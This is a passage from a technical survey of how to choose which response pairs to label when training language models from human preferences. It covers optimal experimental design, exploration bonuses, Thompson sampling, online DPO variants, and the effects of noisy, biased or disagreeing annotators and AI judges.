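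Shen and colleagues apply the design formulas to the network's last layer and recalculate the features after each round. They suspect this works because language-model features are already close to linear in the reward. If the features don't capture something people care about, the design can't select pairs to measure it.

Their results also suggest why near-ties can be poor choices. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved most methods, and entropy-based selection improved the most. Two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often nearly the same answer, so labelling them provides little information. Near-ties across prompts can differ in many features, but part of the information in each label is then about the difference between the prompts, which policy training does not use.

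### Designs for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward for each response, so the same rules apply. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy as log-linear in its last-layer features. The DPO loss then becomes a form of logistic regression with an offset from the reference policy, which allows the usual D-optimal design. The paper's ADPO algorithm chooses pairs for people to label. A second version, ADPO+, selects a subset of an already labelled dataset and uses the existing labels to improve the design.

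With d features and n labels, the error in the estimated log-odds is provably of order d/√n, up to logarithms. The proof allows at most one label per prompt, which is realistic, but it assumes that the prompts and responses are sufficiently diverse.

Lin and colleagues use gradients from throughout the network instead of last-layer features. Their algorithm, ActiveDPO, measures how each response's implied reward changes with the model's parameters, and uses the difference between the two responses' gradients as the pair's feature difference. It then applies a width rule without the σ′ weight. To limit computation, it computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses them to 8,192 numbers.

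The length of a response affects the size of its gradient, so Lin and colleagues rescale every gradient to length 1. Rescaling improved results on a question-answering dataset and made little difference on a summarisation dataset. The paper is inconsistent about whether unscaled gradients favour short or long responses.

An advantage of using the policy's own gradients is that the choice of labels depends on the model being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of example answers and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One of these datasets gave the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. Labels chosen for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

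### Choosing a batch

Labellers work in parallel, and retraining after every label would be slow, so developers usually select many pairs at once. The simplest method is to take the pairs with the highest individual scores, but these can be near-copies of one another because similar pairs get similar scores. If the reward model is uncertain about how much people value humour, the top 50 pairs may all compare a joke with a plain answer.

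For example, labelling 50 pairs, each with an estimated gap of 0.5 ± 1, raises the logarithm of the determinant by 10.6 if the pairs share no features. If they all have the same feature difference, the increase is only 2.5, because each label leaves less uncertainty for the next one to remove.

Some repetition is still useful, because a single label carries little information. Suppose a pool contains many copies of a pair at 0.5 ± 1 and one unrelated pair at 3 ± 1.5. If the estimates stayed the same, weighted D-optimal design would label six copies before switching to the unrelated pair. Without the weight, it would choose the unrelated pair first.

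Finding the best batch exactly is impractical. Lin and colleagues select 50 pairs from 3,000 in each round, which allows about 10^109 different batches. They build the batch greedily, updating the information matrix after each pick so that pairs similar to those already chosen score lower. The update uses only the pairs' features, so labelling can wait until the batch is complete. The version of APO that Das and colleagues tested on language models omits this step and takes the pairs with the widest confidence intervals all at once, so it can select duplicates.

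Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They calculate how sensitive the whole pool's determinant is to each pair's weight, and choose the pairs with the largest effects. A pair with many copies in the pool scores lower than a unique one. But the copies all get the same score, and choosing one does not lower the others' scores.

Du and colleagues first let each pair receive a fractional weight, which makes the problem easy to optimise. They then round the weights to select a batch, and swap pairs in and out as long as doing so improves the result. Developers can also limit duplication directly by allowing at most one comparison from each prompt or group of similar pairs.

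The entropy and largest-gap rules have no comparable update because they score each pair only by its predicted gap. Choosing a pair does not change the predicted gap until the label arrives and the developers retrain the model.

The same limitation affects the σ′ weights in a D-optimal batch. The matrix can change after every pick, but the estimated gaps stay fixed until the next round, so one wrong estimate can distort the whole batch. This may partly explain why weighted D-optimal design worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining in Shen and colleagues' tests, which used batch sizes from 125 to 1,000. Retraining their small network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

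## Collecting labels while the policy trains

When response pairs come from a fixed pool, the choice of which pairs to label affects only what the reward model learns. When the policy being trained generates the responses, each label also changes the policy, and so affects which responses are available to label next.

Collecting labels while the policy trains corrects some errors without any special selection rule. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the reward model overrates the bad answer so much that the trained policy gives it 96% of the time. If developers sample both responses from the reference policy, only 0.2% of pairs compare the bad answer with a different one. That share rises to 7% if they sample both from the trained policy, and to 96% if they sample one from each. A few labels on these pairs are enough to reveal the error.

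Underrated answers get no such correction. Suppose the reward model scored the bad answer correctly but gave the good one −1 instead of 2. The policy would then produce the good answer about once in 27,000 responses, and labellers would almost never see it. Finding such answers takes exploration, which means deliberately trying responses that currently have low estimated rewards.

How much developers can explore depends on who reads the responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two cases. When a chatbot asks its own users to compare two answers, both answers should be good. When developers pay people to label, a poor response does no harm if the label helps to improve the final policy.

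### Optimism bonuses

An optimistic method assumes an uncertain response is as good as the labels so far allow. If the guess is right, the policy has found a good response, and if it is wrong, the next labels lower the estimate. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds optimism to DPO with one extra term. Each round of the method, XPO, has three steps.

1. The current policy generates one response, and the reference policy generates a comparison response ỹ to the same prompt.
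2. A labeller chooses between them.
3. Training looks for the policy π that minimises α · Σ log π(ỹ|x) plus the DPO loss on all labels so far. The sum runs over all the comparison responses so far, and α sets the strength of the bonus.

The extra term favours policies that give typical reference responses a low probability. This is a form of optimism because, in the exact solution of the penalised objective, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the reward of y minus the best value attainable on that prompt. For a given reward, the less likely the policy makes y, the higher that best value must be.

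Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response with reward 0 99% of the time and an unlabelled response the other 1%, and β is 0.5. A policy that assigns the unlabelled response a reward of 0 also gives the ordinary one 99% of the time, so log π(ỹ) is −0.01 when ỹ is the ordinary response. A policy that assigns the unlabelled response a reward of 3 gives the ordinary one 20% of the time, so log π(ỹ) is −1.6. Both policies fit the labels equally well, so XPO selects the second because its log π(ỹ) is lower. That policy will produce the unlabelled response often enough for people to judge it.

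Without a bonus, valuable responses can stay undiscovered for a long time. If one response's reward exceeds every other response's reward by g, the ideal policy puts most of its probability on that response once its reference probability exceeds about e^(−g/β). For g = 1 and β = 0.1, that threshold is one in 22,000. A policy that starts at the reference and samples two responses per round would take about 11,000 rounds to produce a response that rare.

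Xie and colleagues prove that XPO can avoid this exponential dependence on 1/β. If the policies' implied rewards have about the same range as the true ones, its loss after T rounds is at most of order R_max · e^(2·R_max) · √(C/T), ignoring logarithms and the size of the policy class. The coverability C measures how well a single distribution, chosen with hindsight, could cover the responses of every candidate policy. When there are only two possible responses, C is at most 2, however rare the better one is.

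The bound still grows exponentially with the reward range, which is the problem SE-POPO addresses. The theory also sets α in proportion to e^(−2·R_max), which divides the bonus by about 490 million for a range of 10, so developers who use XPO have to tune α by experiment. The training objective is also not convex, and the XPO paper predicts that it will become harder to optimise as β shrinks.

After three iterations on a version of Llama-3-8B, XPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. According to the paper, win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than either gain.

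*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that the existing formulation of such bonuses can fail to be optimistic under a KL penalty. A bonus is optimistic in this sense if it raises probabilities most for responses that earlier policies rarely produced.

### Whether a bonus is necessary

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with the case for bonuses. Its algorithm fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for those estimates as they stand. It then labels one response from that policy against one from the reference policy. With high probability, the total regret over T rounds is at most of order

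e^(1/β) · d · log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how often new comparisons can still surprise the learner, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Apart from any growth in d, regret thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's. Samples from the reference policy therefore already cover everything a candidate policy might do, although the coverage may be extremely thin.

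Online DPO samples both responses from the current policy and has no bonus. For every β below 0.087, Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two possible responses in which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best objective for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. The table compares this with the factor in the greedy guarantee.

| β | Factor in the greedy bound, e^(1/β) | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
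|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | result does not apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | result does not apply |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 259 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 134,000 |

The two results are compatible, because both allow the disadvantage of going without a bonus to grow exponentially as β shrinks. But the gap between their bounds is huge. At β = 0.05, the negative result rules out success only in the first six rounds, and the greedy guarantee is too weak to be useful. The greedy paper leaves open whether its exponential factor is necessary.

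Its assumption about rewards is also restrictive. If no two rewards differ by more than 1, people prefer the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time, so the sigmoid is never close to flat. With a reward range of R_max, the same argument gives a factor of e^(R_max/β), which is about 22,000 when R_max = 10 and β = 1.

The paper's simulations use six possible responses, five features and β = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly more regret than the optimistic methods, and its regret grew at a similar rate. With β = 1, the exponential factor is only 2.7, so the simulations do not test the case in which exploration should matter most. The theorem supports plain sampling when the penalty is strong compared with the rewards, but it offers little guidance for a language model trained at β = 0.1 on rewards that differ by several units.

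### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws one reward function at random from those that fit the labels and acts as if it were true. Suppose all ten members of an ensemble score response A at 2, while eight score response B at 0 and two score it at 4. A greedy method always picks A, because B's average is only 0.8. An optimistic method that uses the highest plausible score always picks B. Thompson sampling picks B 20% of the time. If labels then show that B is poor, the two members that scored it at 4 change their scores, and Thompson sampling stops picking it.

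*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses double Thompson sampling to choose both responses in a pair. The method draws reward functions from an epistemic neural network and picks each response about as often as it is likely to be the best. It needed far fewer labels than passive sampling to reach high performance. But the language model stayed fixed, and the system used the learned rewards only to choose among its responses. When Liu and colleagues reproduced this design, it stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the fixed language model limited which responses were available.

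Their own method, SEA, trains the policy as well.

1. The current policy generates a set of candidate responses.
2. SEA picks one member of a reward ensemble at random, and the candidate with that member's highest score becomes the first response.
3. When real users will read the answers, SEA chooses the second response in the same way, drawing again until the two differ. When paid labellers will read them, it chooses the candidate whose predicted probability of losing to the first response varies most across the ensemble.
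4. The new label updates both the ensemble and the policy. The policy also trains on extra pairs labelled by random members of the ensemble.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarisation with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the labeller. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online training to reach the same win rates. XPO gave a small improvement with the smallest model and none with the larger ones. Muldrew and colleagues' selection method was much more efficient than passive training at 1 billion parameters and about as efficient at 6.9 billion.

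In the 1-billion-parameter tests, active selection improved on passive training, and adding the ensemble's labels improved results further. SEA's advantage therefore comes partly from choosing better pairs for people to label and partly from using the reward model to produce labels without human input.

They also compared three ways of choosing pairs. Drawing both responses by Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training but improved the final policy most slowly. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain reward gap gave the worst responses during training but improved the final policy faster than Thompson sampling did. The version for paid labellers, which pairs a promising response with one that makes the comparison informative, produced the best final policy. Selection therefore works better if it also aims for high reward, even when poor responses during training are acceptable.

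However, that comparison changes two things. The pure-uncertainty rule ignores reward, and it also measures variance in the reward gap, whereas SEA measures variance in the preference probability. Variance in the gap can be large even for pairs where one response is clearly better, and a label on such a pair adds little information. Some of the pure-uncertainty rule's disadvantage may come from this difference rather than from ignoring reward.

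### Asking only when the model is unsure

Developers can also save labels by skipping comparisons whose result they can predict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) analyses this idea for a linear reward with d features. Its algorithm, APPO, requests a label only when the confidence width of the reward gap between two responses exceeds a threshold. The total number of labels is of order d²/Δ_min², up to logarithmic factors, however long training continues. Here Δ_min is the smallest reward difference between a best response and any worse one.

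The number of labels is finite only because the analysis assumes that Δ_min is greater than zero and that developers know its value. Among the possible responses to a prompt, the second-best will nearly always have a reward close to the best one's. With 4,096 features and Δ_min = 0.1, d²/Δ_min² is about 1.7 billion. This figure leaves out a further factor of κ² in the proof, which is about 90 for reward gaps of up to 2.

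The practical version, ADPO, works with DPO and replaces the confidence width with the absolute size of the predicted reward gap. If the gap is below 1.5, a person labels the pair. Otherwise the model trains on its own prediction as if it were a human label. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its text and results follow this rule.) In the experiment, ADPO went through an existing dataset of pairs without generating new ones.

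A predicted gap of 1.5 means 82% confidence, so even if the model were perfectly calibrated, about 18 in 100 human labels would contradict its prediction at the threshold. ADPO's own labels always match the prediction, so the gap keeps growing, as it does for any pair with unanimous labels. The method therefore tends to exaggerate preferences already predicted to be strong, and people never label the pairs it gets confidently wrong.

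Ji and colleagues used ADPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with about 32,000 labels, compared with 62,000 for ordinary DPO. ADPO's average score on six benchmarks was 59.01, slightly higher than DPO's 58.66. Two other results in the paper weaken the conclusion that selecting which examples to label halved the number of labels needed.

- Ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so the second half of the dataset added almost nothing even without selection.
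- When the model skipped confident pairs instead of labelling them itself, the average fell to between 58.44 and 58.50, with 38,000 to 43,000 human labels.

The gain thus came from the model's own labels. It was concentrated in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where ADPO scored 45.5 and DPO 41.9. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO's average was 0.3 points lower than DPO's. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 reduced the number of human labels to 16,000 and raised the TruthfulQA score to 48.4. However, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell to 20.4, below the 27.9 the model scored before preference training.

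### Sampling pairs that follow the true objective

DPO's training signal shrinks on pairs where one response is strongly preferred. If the true reward gap is Δ* and the policy implies a gap of Δ, the average label changes the implied gap in proportion to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), or roughly σ′(Δ)·(Δ* − Δ), and the slope σ′(Δ) is small when the implied gap is large. The gradient of the true penalised objective depends on Δ* − Δ without this slope. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) chooses the pairs so that the slope cancels.

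They define two variants of the current policy π, using the reward r that it implies. One, π⁺, is proportional to π·e^r and favours responses that training has made more likely. The other, π⁻, is proportional to π·e^(−r) and moves back towards the reference policy. Some pairs contain two responses from π, and the rest contain one from π⁺ and one from π⁻. With the right mixture, two responses y and y′ to the same prompt appear together with a frequency proportional to

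π(y)·π(y′)·(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)).

The last factor equals 1/σ′(Δ), so pairs with a weak signal appear more often, by just enough to compensate. With a suitable weight for each prompt, the average DPO update then follows the gradient of the true objective, apart from an error that is small when the implied gaps are close to the true ones.

The cancellation corrects the direction of training but does not make a one-sided label more informative. Suppose the policy splits evenly between two responses whose rewards differ by 6. Ordinary sampling compares them in half of all pairs, and the exact version of PILAF compares them in 99%. Developers get nearly twice as many useful comparisons, but only about one label in 400 goes against the favourite.

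The practical version uses the two kinds of pair equally often and builds π⁺ and π⁻ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the logits, or raw scores, that the current and reference models give each possible next token. The logits for π⁺ are (1 + β) times the current model's minus β times the reference model's, and those for π⁻ are (1 − β) times the current model's plus β times the reference model's. These adjustments are mild at β = 0.1. For example, if training has made a response 1,000 times more likely than it was under the reference policy, π⁺ only doubles its weight. Generating responses takes about 1.5 times as much compute as usual, and the number of labels per pair does not change.

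Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts and used another reward model as the labeller and judge. The table shows the results after the second round of iterative DPO. The penalised objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

| Sampling method | Reward | KL divergence | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
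| Predicted best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Current against reference, with XPO's bonus | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, a reported saving of over 40% in labels and computation. With the policy updated after every batch instead, PILAF's final reward was almost the same as that of ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), but its KL divergence was lower (15.4 against 21.5), so its advantage there was mostly that the policy moved less far for a similar reward.

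### Google DeepMind's test at scale

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 different prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one label per prompt, and compared four procedures.

| Procedure | Source of labelled responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
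|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Reward model first, then policy |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Random | Both retrained from the start each time |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of sixteen | Both after every batch |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Most uncertain pair of sixteen | Both after every batch |

A batch contains 64 prompts. For each prompt, the information-directed procedure works as follows.

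1. The current policy generates sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. One hundred versions of the reward model predict the preference probability for each pair.
3. The simulated labeller judges the pair whose predicted probability has the greatest variance.
4. The new labels update the reward model, and the reward model then updates the policy.

The hundred versions form an epistemic neural network. They share one language model and one main output network, and each adds its own trainable network and fixed random prior. Together, the extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

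In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least uncertain pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most uncertain was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two would provide almost no information, because they mean the same thing. The examples come from the start of training, and the pairs favoured for labelling change as labels accumulate.

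To train the policy, the algorithm takes two responses y and y′ and changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant that the authors call an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives y a 90% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.4 for y and −0.4 for y′. An ε of 0.05, for instance, would change them to +0.45 and −0.35. As in PAR, an extreme score cannot produce an extreme signal.

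Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint limited the damage but gave worse results than the nudge. One plausible explanation is that lowering a response's probability shifts it to other responses nobody has checked, and the nudge keeps more of it on responses the policy produces.

The algorithm also has a KL penalty, but the penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights, so the policy can drift far from the starting model over time. Theorems that assume a fixed reference policy, including the greedy-sampling result, do not cover this procedure.

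With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed training matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This is a more than tenfold reduction in labels, compared with the two- to fivefold gains that the paper attributes to earlier work.

The tenfold figure combines the benefits of online training and of choosing which pairs to label. The comparison between the online and information-directed procedures comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing pairs, and the information-directed procedure did better. It also used a larger output network for the reward model, but the paper reports that the larger network did not help the other procedures. The paper quantifies only the combined reduction, so it is unclear how much of it comes from choosing pairs.

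Some of the gain from online training could come from making more use of each label instead of from labelling fresher responses. The online procedures label responses from the current policy, but they also use the nudge and train on the best and worst of sixteen responses as ranked by the reward model. After each labelled batch, they train on another 64 prompts without new labels. The offline procedure does none of this and trains its policy on random pairs.

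The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels by extrapolating curves fitted to the experiments, which ended at 200,000 labels. For that saving, offline training would have to need a billion labels, 5,000 times the largest number tested. The projection also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100% along the fitted curves, with the shortfall shrinking as a power of the number of labels. The two quoted savings imply that the exponent is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

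The experiment simulated human labels using a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. This model scored each response, and the sigmoid of the difference between two scores set the probability of each simulated choice. The experiment also used this model to evaluate the final policies. The labels therefore followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with no careless answers, and the simulated labellers' preferences matched the standard used for testing. Selection could help less with human labellers if the pairs that look most uncertain are also those people judge least reliably.

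The method uses more computation to reduce the number of labels needed, generating sixteen responses for every pair it submits for labelling. This is worthwhile when a human label costs a dollar or more. But the method can only choose among responses that the policy already produces. A response with a probability of one in 22,000 would appear among the sixteen candidates for only about one prompt in 1,400, and no rule for choosing pairs can select a response that hasn't been generated.

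## Noisy and biased annotators

Unlike Google DeepMind's simulated labellers, real labellers get tired, have biases and disagree with each other, more so on some pairs than on others. The choice of which pairs to label therefore affects the quality of the labels as well as their number.

### Reliability at different reward gaps

Even under the Bradley–Terry model, labels contradict the true order most often on near-ties, so a rule that prioritises near-ties collects the least reliable labels. This unreliability alone is not a reason to reject the rule, because Fisher information already accounts for this kind of disagreement.

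The formula leaves out other faults, which also reverse near-ties most easily. Suppose labellers slightly favour whichever response they read second, adding 0.3 to its log-odds of being chosen. If the first response is better by 0.2 on the same scale, the majority picks the second. If the first is better by 4, its share of the labels falls only from 98.2% to 97.6%.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair of responses and label one as slightly better, better or much better, with no option to declare a tie. Their raw agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and dropped another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, partly because they had removed the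 labels that disagreed. A rule that favours near-ties when choosing pairs to label would select more of the pairs that this team paid to label and then discarded.

They also write that people make more mistakes when a preference is slight than when it is strong. They argue this from common sense without measuring it, but their data offer indirect evidence. Annotators favoured the second response in 56% of slight preferences and 52% of stronger ones. A small position bias that matters most on close pairs fits these figures better than a difference in model quality. If better models had produced the second response more often, the imbalance would normally be at least as large among strong preferences.

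One way to use the strength of a preference is to multiply each pair's loss by it:

loss = −m · log σ(Δ),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". On RewardBench, this raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. When training started from a model already fitted to ratings, it raised the score from 92.7 to 93.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weighted loss resists labelling errors because it gives less weight to slight preferences. The comparison does not isolate that effect, since the weights also tell the model how large each preference is.

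The weights can also distort the reward gap. Suppose the true gap on a set of similar pairs is 1, so 73% of labels favour the better response. If annotators mark those preferences as "better" and the other 27% as "slightly better", the weighted votes split 146 to 27, and the fitted gap is 1.7. Weighting by strength works against selecting near-ties too, because developers would seek out close pairs and then give their labels the least weight.

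*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labelling pairs with small predicted reward gaps gave better results. But the labels came from a simulated labeller, and the study assumed that every pair took equal effort to label, however hard it would be for a person to judge. Sun and colleagues note that the share of correct labels depends on the labeller's ability and the difference between the responses. In their model, comparing responses to different prompts improves label quality because the reward gaps are larger on average.

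### Random error, bias and disagreement

The benefit of collecting more labels depends on why the existing ones look wrong. Suppose one response is better than another by 1. The table shows the result of fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to unlimited labels on that pair.

| Labellers | Share choosing the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 73% | 1 |
| 10% of choices reversed by accident | 68% | 0.78 |
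| A bias of 1.5 towards the worse response, which is longer | 38% | −0.5 |
| 73% always prefer one response, 27% always prefer the other | 73% | 1 |

Enough labels will reveal the right order despite random error, but the fitted reward gap stays too small unless the link function includes the error rate.

With a systematic bias, more labels make developers nearly certain of the wrong order, because the standard error of the fitted gap falls from about 0.21 after 100 labels to 0.02 after 10,000. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a bound with the same structure for a different problem, in which the learner cannot fully observe the state of its environment. One part of the reward error vanishes as comparisons accumulate, but another part, caused by an inaccurate model of the environment, remains.

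Real disagreement among annotators can produce the same labels as a mild preference that everyone shares. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. If everyone has the mild preference, two independent answers from one person match about 61% of the time, but if people hold fixed and opposing views, the answers almost always match. A dataset with one label per pair and no record of who gave it usually cannot distinguish the two.

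No single reward describes both groups in the last row of the table. A fitted gap of 1 understates the majority's preference and has the wrong sign for the minority. Liu, Shi and Sun ask whether the target should be the average preference, a subgroup's, each individual's, or a compromise that is robust across people. More labels can make the estimate of any of these targets more precise, but they don't determine which one to use.

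### How the choice of pairs changes the fitted reward

When people disagree, their combined preferences can form a cycle even if every individual is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so the best-fitting scores depend on how often developers ask about each pair.

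| Share of labels on A–B, B–C, C–A | Fitted rewards of A, B, C | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.73, 0.37, 0 | 68% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.39, 0.69, 0 | 80% |

The true share preferring A to C is 33% in every row. To find the middle row, note that maximum likelihood makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. By symmetry, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Calling it g, the condition for A is

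0.45 · σ(g) + 0.10 · σ(2g) = 0.45 · 2/3 + 0.10 · 1/3,

which gives g ≈ 0.37. If the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, training at β = 0.25 on these rewards yields a policy that chooses A 78% of the time. With equal sampling, the policy would choose each response a third of the time. Asking less often about A–B instead of C–A would have put B on top, and asking less often about B–C would have put C on top.

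Munos and colleagues prove that when both responses in each pair come from the same policy, the best-fitting reward correctly predicts how often each response beats that policy's responses on average. It may still get individual pairs wrong. If no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, a different distribution over the same responses will give different reward gaps, even with unlimited labels. The fitted reward can therefore change during online training just because the policy has changed.

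Active selection can also hide a cycle. Suppose the first labels cover only A–B and B–C, as in the last row of the table. The predicted gaps are then 0.69 for A–B, 0.69 for B–C and 1.39 for A–C. A rule that labels the pair with the smallest predicted gap keeps choosing A–B and B–C, so annotators never compare C with A. A width rule would choose that pair next, because the uncertainty in its gap combines the uncertainty in the other two.

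Munos and colleagues propose learning a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent a cycle of preferences, and with unlimited data its predictions do not depend on how often each pair was sampled. With limited data it still has to extrapolate to pairs that nobody labelled. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the three-person example, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

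They contrast this with a case in which the groups behind a cycle differ slightly in size and maximising the reward leads to a single response. The contrast holds only without a KL penalty. If the groups make up about 31%, 34% and 34% of the population, the reward gaps are so small that a policy trained at β = 0.1 from equal reference probabilities would still give the three responses probabilities of roughly 40%, 33% and 27%.

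### Biased AI judges and active selection

Du and colleagues study a setting in which an AI judge labels the selected pairs and people label a separate, trusted sample. The goal is to learn the reward that fits people's preferences. They worry mainly that judge biases that would cancel out in a random sample may not cancel out in the selected pairs.

Suppose a reward model has one feature, accuracy, and in every pair 73% of people choose the more accurate answer. The pairs are labelled by a judge that also prefers longer answers. It chooses the more accurate answer 83% of the time when that answer is longer and 63% of the time when it is shorter. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the judge's average is 73%, and the fitted reward gap between the more and less accurate answers is correct. If a selection rule draws 80% of its pairs from the first kind, the average rises to 79% and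 the fitted gap rises from 1 to 1.3. The gap now includes part of the judge's preference for length, even though the judge has not changed.

In general, the distortion depends on the average of

δ · z

over the selected pairs, where δ is the judge's preference probability minus people's, and z is the feature difference. In the example, this average is 0 under random sampling and 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 after selection. Calibrating the judge on randomly chosen pairs does not prevent the problem, because a calibration that holds on those pairs can fail on the selected ones.

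Du and colleagues model the judge's log-odds as w·z + b·u, where w·z is the human reward gap, u contains features that may influence the judge differently from people, such as the difference in length between the two answers, and b gives the weights of those features. Human labels depend only on w·z. Fitting human and judge labels together separates the judge's bias from the human reward, but if the more accurate answer is always the longer one, judge labels can be used to estimate only the sum of the two effects.

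The information about w that remains after allowing for the bias is

A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ.

Here A is the information about w if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. In the accuracy and length example, a set of pairs loses none of the judge's information about accuracy if the more accurate answer is longer in half of them. If it is longer in 80% of them, the set loses 36% (0.6²) of that information, assuming every label is equally noisy. If it is always longer, the set loses all the information. C also determines how far a small change in the judge's bias shifts the fitted reward, so reducing the overlap limits this shift as well as the loss of information.

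Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), picks pairs using this remaining information, weighted by its effect on the policy. They tested it on archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The table shows averages over all these settings. Regret is again measured against an estimated target reward.

| Method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
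|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Judge labels pairs with highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Judge labels random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD without the bias adjustment in selection | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Selecting by entropy, which favours near-ties, was worse than selecting at random and worse than collecting no new labels at all.

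NAOD's 29% advantage is over the version that corrects for bias when fitting the reward but not during selection. That version also did worse than ordinary D-optimal design, over which NAOD had a 19% advantage. The differences in accuracy are tiny, with random selection 0.05 percentage points less accurate than NAOD.

NAOD also requires a description of the kinds of bias to look for. Du and colleagues learned this description from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and judge labels, and did not count those comparisons towards the budget. With too little of this data, errors in the description can cancel the benefit of the adjustment. In a simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, the version without the adjustment did better when earlier comparisons were scarce. The two were about equal with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

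### Repeating a label or labelling a new pair

Developers with a fixed budget can ask several people about the same pair or spread the labels over more pairs. Suppose they want to estimate an effect that many pairs share, such as the value of a clearer explanation. Each pair's gap equals that effect plus a deviation with variance τ², due to everything else about the two responses. A single label measures a gap with variance v, which is about 4 near a tie. If N labels are divided so that each pair gets k, there are N/k pairs, and the variance of the estimated effect is

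(τ² + v/k) / (N/k) = (k·τ² + v) / N.

The variance grows with k, so one label per pair is best. With τ² = 1 and v = 4, using three labels per pair takes 40% more labels in total to reach the same precision. Repeat labels average out label noise, but labels on new pairs do this too, and they also average out differences between pairs.

Labelling the same pair repeatedly becomes worthwhile when new pairs are expensive to produce, for instance because each response takes hours of computation. If producing a pair costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per pair is √(c·v)/τ. With the same values of τ² and v, this gives four labels per pair when c is 4.

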